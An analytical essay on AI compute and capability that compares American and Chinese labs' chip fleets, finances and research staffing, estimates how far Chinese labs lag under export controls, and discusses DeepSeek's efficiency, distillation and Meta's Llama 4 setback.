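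Microsoft and Amazon rent out huge fleets of AI chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, their own AI labs appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. So owning chips isn't enough to reach the frontier, and a lab that can afford to rent them doesn't need to own them. The five labs in the table together used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running worldwide. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, image and video models and other uses.

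Ownership affects cost. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour, under half the price of renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company. The same research budget could therefore buy DeepMind more than twice as much compute as it would buy a lab that rents Nvidia chips.

### Research, experiments and customers

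Popular products help a lab pay for more chips, but serving their users takes up many chips that researchers could otherwise use. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving its roughly one billion users. R&D had a larger share in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, but its spending on R&D compute grew only about 1.6-fold, from around $5 billion to around $8 billion.

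Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. That suggests it had at least 0.6 million H100-equivalents for R&D, compared with about 0.9 million at OpenAI, so the gap between the two labs was probably narrower in research than in total compute. DeepMind may have had around 1 million, but the evidence is weak because it comes from an Alphabet accounting line that also covers some legal and philanthropic costs.

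AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. It calculates that cost by dividing a model's training FLOP by the operations a chip completes per hour in practice, which is well below its peak, and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. Final runs took 9.6% of the R&D compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either Chinese company's.

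The rest paid for small-scale tests of new ideas, trial runs of increasing size, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. A large training run is expensive to repeat, so a lab wants to know beforehand which methods will work at that scale. A lab at the frontier also has many plausible directions to explore and nobody ahead of it to copy.

Followers should be able to skip some of this work and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's high share also comes from one uncertain estimate for a video model, and without its video models, its share falls to about 12%. The three shares measure dollars rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

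Even so, the training-compute figures in the MIT regression describe perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

### Money

The financial figures vary in quality. SpaceX and Anthropic have published prospectuses, the documents a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed its own confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so its figures come from press reports. Alphabet and Meta don't report their labs' finances separately.

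| Lab | Revenue, 2025 | Spending, 2025 | More recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $34 billion in total, of which $16.3 billion on cloud compute | annual revenue rate above $40 billion in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion on cloud compute | revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| SpaceXAI, including the social network X | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion of capital spending | $7.7 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 |
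| Google DeepMind | not separate | most of a $16.8 billion line for shared AI research and corporate costs | $5.4 billion on the same line in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | not separate | not separate | not separate |

The *Financial Times* published OpenAI's 2025 totals, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. SpaceX's totals come from *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a breakdown of the company's prospectus.

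The spending column mixes rent with purchases. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on one year's use of other companies' chips. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that it will use for years, which comes to about $2 billion a year if the cost is spread over six years. A lab that rents can therefore start with less money than one that buys, which must pay most of the cost in advance.

SpaceXAI got that money from its parent, SpaceX. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, earned $7.2 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, while the AI unit made an operating loss of $6.4 billion and took 61% of the group's capital spending. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI unit spent $7.7 billion on capital projects, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. That was more than Anthropic's cloud bill for all of 2025. Despite its capital and growing fleet,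 the unit didn't attract many customers. Its revenue that quarter was $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

Anthropic has gone from relying on investors to covering its computing costs with revenue. Its 2025 revenue covered only about two thirds of its cloud bill, so investors paid for the rest, along with salaries and other expenses. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, puts that year's operating loss at more than $8 billion. The headline loss was $42 billion, but Dina (2026) notes in *We must pay Google the difference* that $34 billion of it was an accounting charge. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue of $16.8 billion exceeded the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure.

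*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so in 2026 the company has been short of chips more than of cash. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year as the leading labs competed for supply. But Anthropic has promised to pay far more for compute than it holds in cash. Reports in September put those commitments at $518 billion, most of which it cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in the prospectus filed in late October. If sales disappoint, capital could quickly become scarce again.

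Anthropic has passed OpenAI in reported revenue, but the two companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports annual revenue rates of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July and more than $40 billion for OpenAI in August. OpenAI estimated earlier in the year that its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's figure by about a quarter, which would still leave Anthropic slightly ahead at about $49 billion. Other companies that mainly develop models were below $1 billion. Within this group, only OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for a frontier computing fleet largely from sales, and the others need a rich parent company or patient investors.

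### Staff

Research staff are harder to count than chips because estimates of total headcount usually don't separate the people who train models from those who sell them or run the offices. Budgets give a rough idea. OpenAI had about $19 billion of R&D expenses in 2025, of which about $8 billion went on compute and the remaining $11 billion or so on staff, data and other costs. Alphabet reports shared AI research and corporate costs together, and the total was about 90% of OpenAI's R&D expenses.

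Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the company's lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Nobody outside Meta can check that, because the company hasn't defined who counts as a researcher or which chips it includes. But the promise shows that Meta used chips to help attract highly paid staff.

### A ranking test with five labs

If compute decides who leads, the labs should rank in roughly the same order by compute as by capability. The table below uses the ECI scores from the first section for capability. It also converts each lab's compute into months behind OpenAI, based on the fourfold yearly growth of OpenAI's fleet. At that rate, a lab with half of OpenAI's compute is six months behind.

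| Lab | Compute rank, end of 2025 | ECI rank, end of 2025 | ECI rank, August 2026 | Months behind in compute | Months behind on the ECI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

At the end of 2025, the labs ranked in nearly the same order by compute as by capability, with only Meta and SpaceXAI out of place. For every lab except Meta, the lag in compute was within two months of the lag in capability.

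Five labs can be ranked in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If capability had nothing to do with compute, the two rankings would match perfectly one time in 120. Four other orders differ from a perfect match by one swap of neighbours, so a match at least as close as the one at the end of 2025 would arise by chance five times in 120, or about 4%, which many researchers would call statistically significant.

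The result doesn't hold if the dates compared change slightly, though. By August 2026 Anthropic had passed both OpenAI and Google, and three pairs of labs ranked in the opposite order to their compute the previous December. Of the 120 possible orders, 29 match at least that well, so a random order would do so 24% of the time. Comparing capability at the end of 2025 with compute a year earlier, when Google DeepMind probably ranked first and Meta third, also gives 24%. That comparison is arguably fairer, since a lab develops its models with the chips it has in the preceding months.

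The labs' order by compute is uncertain. If each lab's true figure lies within its 90% interval, 30 orders are possible. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic, which leaves 15. One of these matches the ECI ranking at the end of 2025 exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 120. For the order that matches worst, a random order would do at least as well 59% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with a strong link between compute and capability, and also with no link.

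Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers these five labs because they probably have the most compute of any AI developer, so it can't show how well a lab with fewer resources might do. It leaves out Moonshot, for example, whose Kimi K3 scored as high as Google's best model in August.

A ranking also cannot show whether more compute leads to better models, because labs with better models attract the money to rent more chips. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, faster than any other lab's in the group, while its revenue grew about twelvefold. The five cases therefore rule out very little. They are evidence against the idea that a large fleet of chips guarantees a good model, since Meta had about a million H100-equivalents and was 19 months behind. They do not show whether every leader needs a large fleet, because no lab in the sample had a small one.

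### Whether staff can replace compute

A lab with fewer chips might make up for it with more or better researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function. A common form, with a constant elasticity of substitution, is:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity σ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising lab will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

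Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and a small lab has as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute. At an elasticity of 2, the small lab's output is (0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5)², or 43% of the rival's, and it needs 2.8 times the rival's staff to catch up. At an elasticity of 0.5, its output is 1 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), or 18% of the rival's. Unlimited staff would raise this only to 20%, because it would remove only the last term in the bracket.

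| Elasticity | Output with a tenth of the compute and equal staff | Staff needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times the rival's |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times the rival's |
| 0.5 | 18% | no number is enough |

The gaps among the five American labs are smaller. Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If research compute was in the same proportion, Anthropic would have needed 1.4 times OpenAI's research staff to equal its output at an elasticity of 2, and 1.9 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Better researchers could substitute for some of the extra staff. SpaceXAI had 35% of OpenAI's compute, so it would have needed twice OpenAI's research staff at an elasticity of 2. At 0.5, no amount of hiring would have been enough, because a lab with less than half its rival's research compute can't catch up that way if compute and staff have equal weights.

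Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of researchers relative to compute with the amount of compute each lab used per employee. Wages rose while compute became far cheaper, and the labs responded by using much more compute per employee. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

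Their other equation uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, so the number a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that a near-full-size experiment came to cost more, even though each calculation cost less. With this equation, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments.

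The two equations contradict each other, and neither result is secure. The value near zero holds up fairly well in Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, but the high value is more fragile, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The high value drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and with a standard error of 0.67 it could easily be 1. With a different calculation of compute prices it is 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies complements.

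The low estimate has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every lab in every year, although the equation is supposed to study that number. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it fits 98% of the variation. Denain and Wu's results suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs in 2024, far more than the assumed third. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, that would do no harm, but nobody knows whether it was stable, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

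Headcounts add further error because they include sales and office staff. The estimates are correct only if researchers made up a constant share of staff, which is unlikely at companies that built large sales operations during the period.

The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can trust small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and says that small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, so a small test would have understated it. But some ideas do carry over from small runs, or labs wouldn't spend so much on those runs. An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems most plausible for methods whose value depends on scale, and a higher one for work such as cleaning data or writing faster code.

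Staff and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because labs now use AI agents for part of the research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Whitfill and Wu's model treats such agents as extra workers whose number depends on the compute available to run them. If agents do more of the research, a lab with few chips will be short of labour as well as compute for experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, if agents can do only some parts of the research, human researchers become the bottleneck for the rest, and adding compute for agents helps less and less.

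## Chinese labs under chip export controls

The five American labs all had large fleets of chips. Chinese labs are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how far a lab can get without a large supply of them, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Several of these labs have excellent researchers, and some have plenty of money.

### The rules and the leaks

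The rules have changed almost every year, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fit them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US government bars exports of chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of the links between chips. This rules out Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 instead, which calculate as fast but exchange data more slowly. |
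| October 2023 | The government drops the limit on links and adds one on computing power per unit of chip area, which rules out the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory. |
| December 2024 | The government restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own AI chips. |
| January 2025 | The Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, joins a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. |
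| April 2025 | The H20 now needs a licence too, and Nvidia's official sales to China stop. |
| August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying it. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. |

In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to ship H200s to China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

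Chinese labs got more chips than the export controls alone would suggest. Some bought early. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had about 10,000 A100s before the first rule, and China's internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800s while those were legal. Others bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and US prosecutors described one network in December 2025 that had handled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Chinese companies also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia, because the rules mostly cover selling chips, not using them remotely.

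Even so, Chinese labs are short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the total, so 5% is roughly 1 million, less than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Those smuggled in 2024 would add about a tenth, but nobody has a good figure for the rented ones. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, which can differ a lot from speed in practice.

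### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Several groups have measured the lag. Epoch AI compared Chinese with American models on the ECI, and in May 2026 it compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists nine important releases between January 2025 and July 2026, eight of them from Chinese labs.

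Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for hacking and other cybersecurity skills, as did the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of tasks they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

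| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | open and closed models on task length, September 2026 | about 4.4 |
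| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was at most one point better. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December.

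Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In October it scored 55, three points below the leading Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the average lag from four months to six. The loose rule probably helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag for open-weight models, three months from January 2023 to October 2025, is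 so much lower than the seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Meta's Llama, which was open-weight but American, is another reason, because it came within a point of the record in 2024.

Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier depend on which tests researchers choose. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, was about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and matches V3 to Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old.

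Open models are further behind on tests that labs can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Chinese labs may concentrate slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear to be right behind the leaders. The newsletter still describes the models as strong, but says open models are very far behind on the unusual tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

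The cybersecurity results also show a larger lag on long tasks. On short, specific tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. That comparison uses fewer tests, and it's unclear whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

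I think a typical lag of four to eight months fits most of these results, though I couldn't defend that range to the month. On public tests, the best Chinese model is three months behind shortly after its release. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, and American labs hold back some of their strongest.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the case people cite most often when they argue that compute matters less than the big American labs believe. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. High-Flyer had used machine learning for trading and already owned a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, so DeepSeek began with both chips and engineers. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek did not need to please outside investors or sell a product quickly.

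Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign labs to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice that again because they used data less efficiently.

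His staff were mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students and people a few years into their careers. He said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had returned from overseas. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers there earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while those at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000. The gap is about two to one even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

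DeepSeek's engineers designed their models around the chips they could get:

- V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts, a network with many parts of which only a few work on any given token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, which makes each step of training much cheaper.
- A method called multi-head latent attention keeps a compressed record of the text that the model has already read, so the model needs less memory.
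- The engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.
- The H800's weak point was its slow links. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing the traffic between chips.

V3's technical report says its training took 2.79 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Five months earlier, Meta had used about 31 million hours on the H100, which has faster links between chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 scored higher on the ECI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses that o1's took ten times as much. R1 was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. It scores several of the model's answers to a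 question against each other, so it doesn't need a second network to evaluate them.

The $5.6 million that many people took for the cost of building V3 was only the rental value of the final training run. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek was similar, the research compute around V3 cost $25 million to $45 million. That is still far less than the $5 billion or so OpenAI spent in 2024, though OpenAI's figure covers a year of work on many models. Outside estimates of the value of DeepSeek's hardware went above $1 billion, and US officials have accused the company of trying to get round the export controls through shell companies.

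DeepSeek came within months of OpenAI with far less compute, though it had more than a tiny team and a few million dollars. It has since stayed roughly five to seven months behind the record on the ECI in 2025 and 2026. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had used less compute to train it. They planned to fix that with a larger pre-training run.

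### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Moonshot has come closest to the frontier recently. Alibaba is one of its investors, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* mentions. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

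Interconnects' *Kimi K3* contrasts Moonshot's progress with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek was unusually quick to adopt a new idea, whereas Moonshot advanced by scaling up known methods in data, model design and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. In late 2025, Moonshot staff told users on Reddit that they trained on H800s, had fewer and weaker chips than American labs, and tried to make full use of each one.

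Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, is under the tightest restrictions of the three because it needs a licence for any American technology. Its GLM models led other open-weight models in June 2026 and again on cybersecurity in the autumn, but were nine months behind the record on the ECI in August. Tang Jie, one of its founders, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

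MiniMax, like DeepSeek, has published strikingly low training costs. In June 2025 it reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model cost about $535,000 on 512 H800s. Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, this covers only one stage of training one model.

Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs could devote a huge amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

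Researchers at Chinese labs have reasons to complain about a chip shortage, because it excuses a lag and strengthens the case for government help. But their companies sell models, and some sell shares, so admitting to customers and investors that they are behind could hurt them. Those who admit it anyway are probably telling the truth.

### Inventing and copying on a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put such a lab ahead, since the other two require a leader to follow. Any of the three closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rivals, because a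 tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

Poorer labs can invent new methods, as DeepSeek did with latent attention and GRPO. They may also take more risks, because a failed experiment with a new design wastes less compute when the training run is small. But testing an idea takes compute, some ideas bring larger gains at larger scale, and the richest labs can hire away the best researchers. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. I find this the weaker part of the argument, because those two companies also had many of the best researchers, so we can't tell from the list how much was due to chips and how much to people.

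Copying a method is quicker than inventing it, but a lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the rival has a three-month lead. DeepSeek also publishes its own methods, which OpenAI can use with more chips. Epoch AI cites research on companies in general, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. That benefit is far too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

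### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs more clearly helps followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn this way when it used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training set had 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition; MATH, an easier mathematics test; and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Size here means active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

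| Model | Size (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion parameters nearly equals the teacher on MATH. The smallest student gets 34% on GPQA, where guessing among the four choices would get 25%. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A lab could therefore look good on one mathematics benchmark with very little pre-training compute, but broad knowledge is harder to transfer through distillation.

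Broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tests of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. A lab still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a strong reasoning model, and the leaders can keep their best models private.

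If American companies are right, Chinese labs have had a lot of material to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax held about 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, a rough guess that Epoch AI uses, MiniMax would have got about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. DeepSeek would have got 1.5 billion, which is useful for teaching a narrow skill but can hardly account for a whole model.

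In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, including for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek's researchers had written in *Nature* a year earlier that V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that they hadn't collected those answers deliberately.

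The events of autumn 2026 are a rough test of the agencies' claim. After American labs strengthened their defences, Chinese labs released no flagship model for about two months, and people in China began to ask whether their models had relied on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, treats it as the clearest counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, and repeats Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its own model design. The release makes total dependence hard to defend, but distillation could still have contributed a lot, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences went up, or got past them.

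### What a short lag implies

People disagree about what to conclude from the lag between Chinese and American labs. Some argue that if labs with a fraction of the chips are only months behind, compute can't matter as much as American companies claim. Others point out that American models have set every record on the ECI since 2023, and conclude that the chip shortage must be holding Chinese labs back.

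The speed of progress largely resolves this. Suppose two labs have equally good methods, but one always has ten times the compute of the other. If training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve between threefold and tenfold, the estimates from the regression studies, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. The poorer lab then reaches any given level after the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold:

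lag = ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or ln 10 / ln 50 = 0.59 years

A tenfold compute handicap should produce a lag of about seven to ten months. The average lag is seven months, so a short lag is not evidence that compute is unimportant. By the same arithmetic, a four-month lag corresponds to a handicap of only 2.5 to 3.7 times. Distillation could account for the difference, as Epoch AI guesses, but so could rented and smuggled chips. The calculation also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, which has been a poor guide since reasoning models arrived. The tenfold ratio comes from MiniMax and Zhipu, not from Moonshot or Alibaba.

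It is hard to attribute the whole lag to export controls, because Chinese labs also have less revenue, pay lower salaries and lose researchers to the United States. The ECI also has no scores from before the controls that would show where the labs started. Liang's complaint about chips is good evidence that the controls held back DeepSeek, which had money, but weaker evidence about MiniMax and Zhipu, which might never have been able to afford as many chips as American labs.

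Some companies have fallen behind despite unrestricted access to chips. Although the French company Mistral can buy any chip Nvidia sells, it was 17 months behind the record in August 2026, when Moonshot was four months behind. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December by Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has one of the world's largest chip fleets. Chinese labs have done better than several unrestricted companies, but none has taken the lead. This evidence suggests that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can get within months of the frontier if it is very good at everything else, but probably can't pass them.

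The next few years should provide a stronger test, because American companies are building data centres much faster than Chinese companies are. If the compute ratio grew from ten to thirty, the same formula would predict a lag of 10 to 15 months. If the lag instead stayed at four to eight months, that would be serious evidence that compute matters less than it seems to now.

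## Meta and xAI: labs that fell behind despite their computing power

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the clearest cases against the idea that computing power alone decides which labs lead. Both could buy almost any chip on the market, yet at the end of 2025 Meta was 19 months behind the record and xAI was seven months behind. Chinese labs came within months of the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' chips, and one of them, DeepSeek, was no further behind than xAI.

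### Meta's failure with Llama 4

In July 2024 Meta was close to the frontier. It had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice the training compute of GPT-4, and the model came within a point of the ECI record. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned more than 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year. These included a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta intended for its next generation of models.

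Meta's Llama 4 arrived in April 2025 and was a flop. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick. It trained a much larger one, Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it. Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's next model scored 52 a year later.

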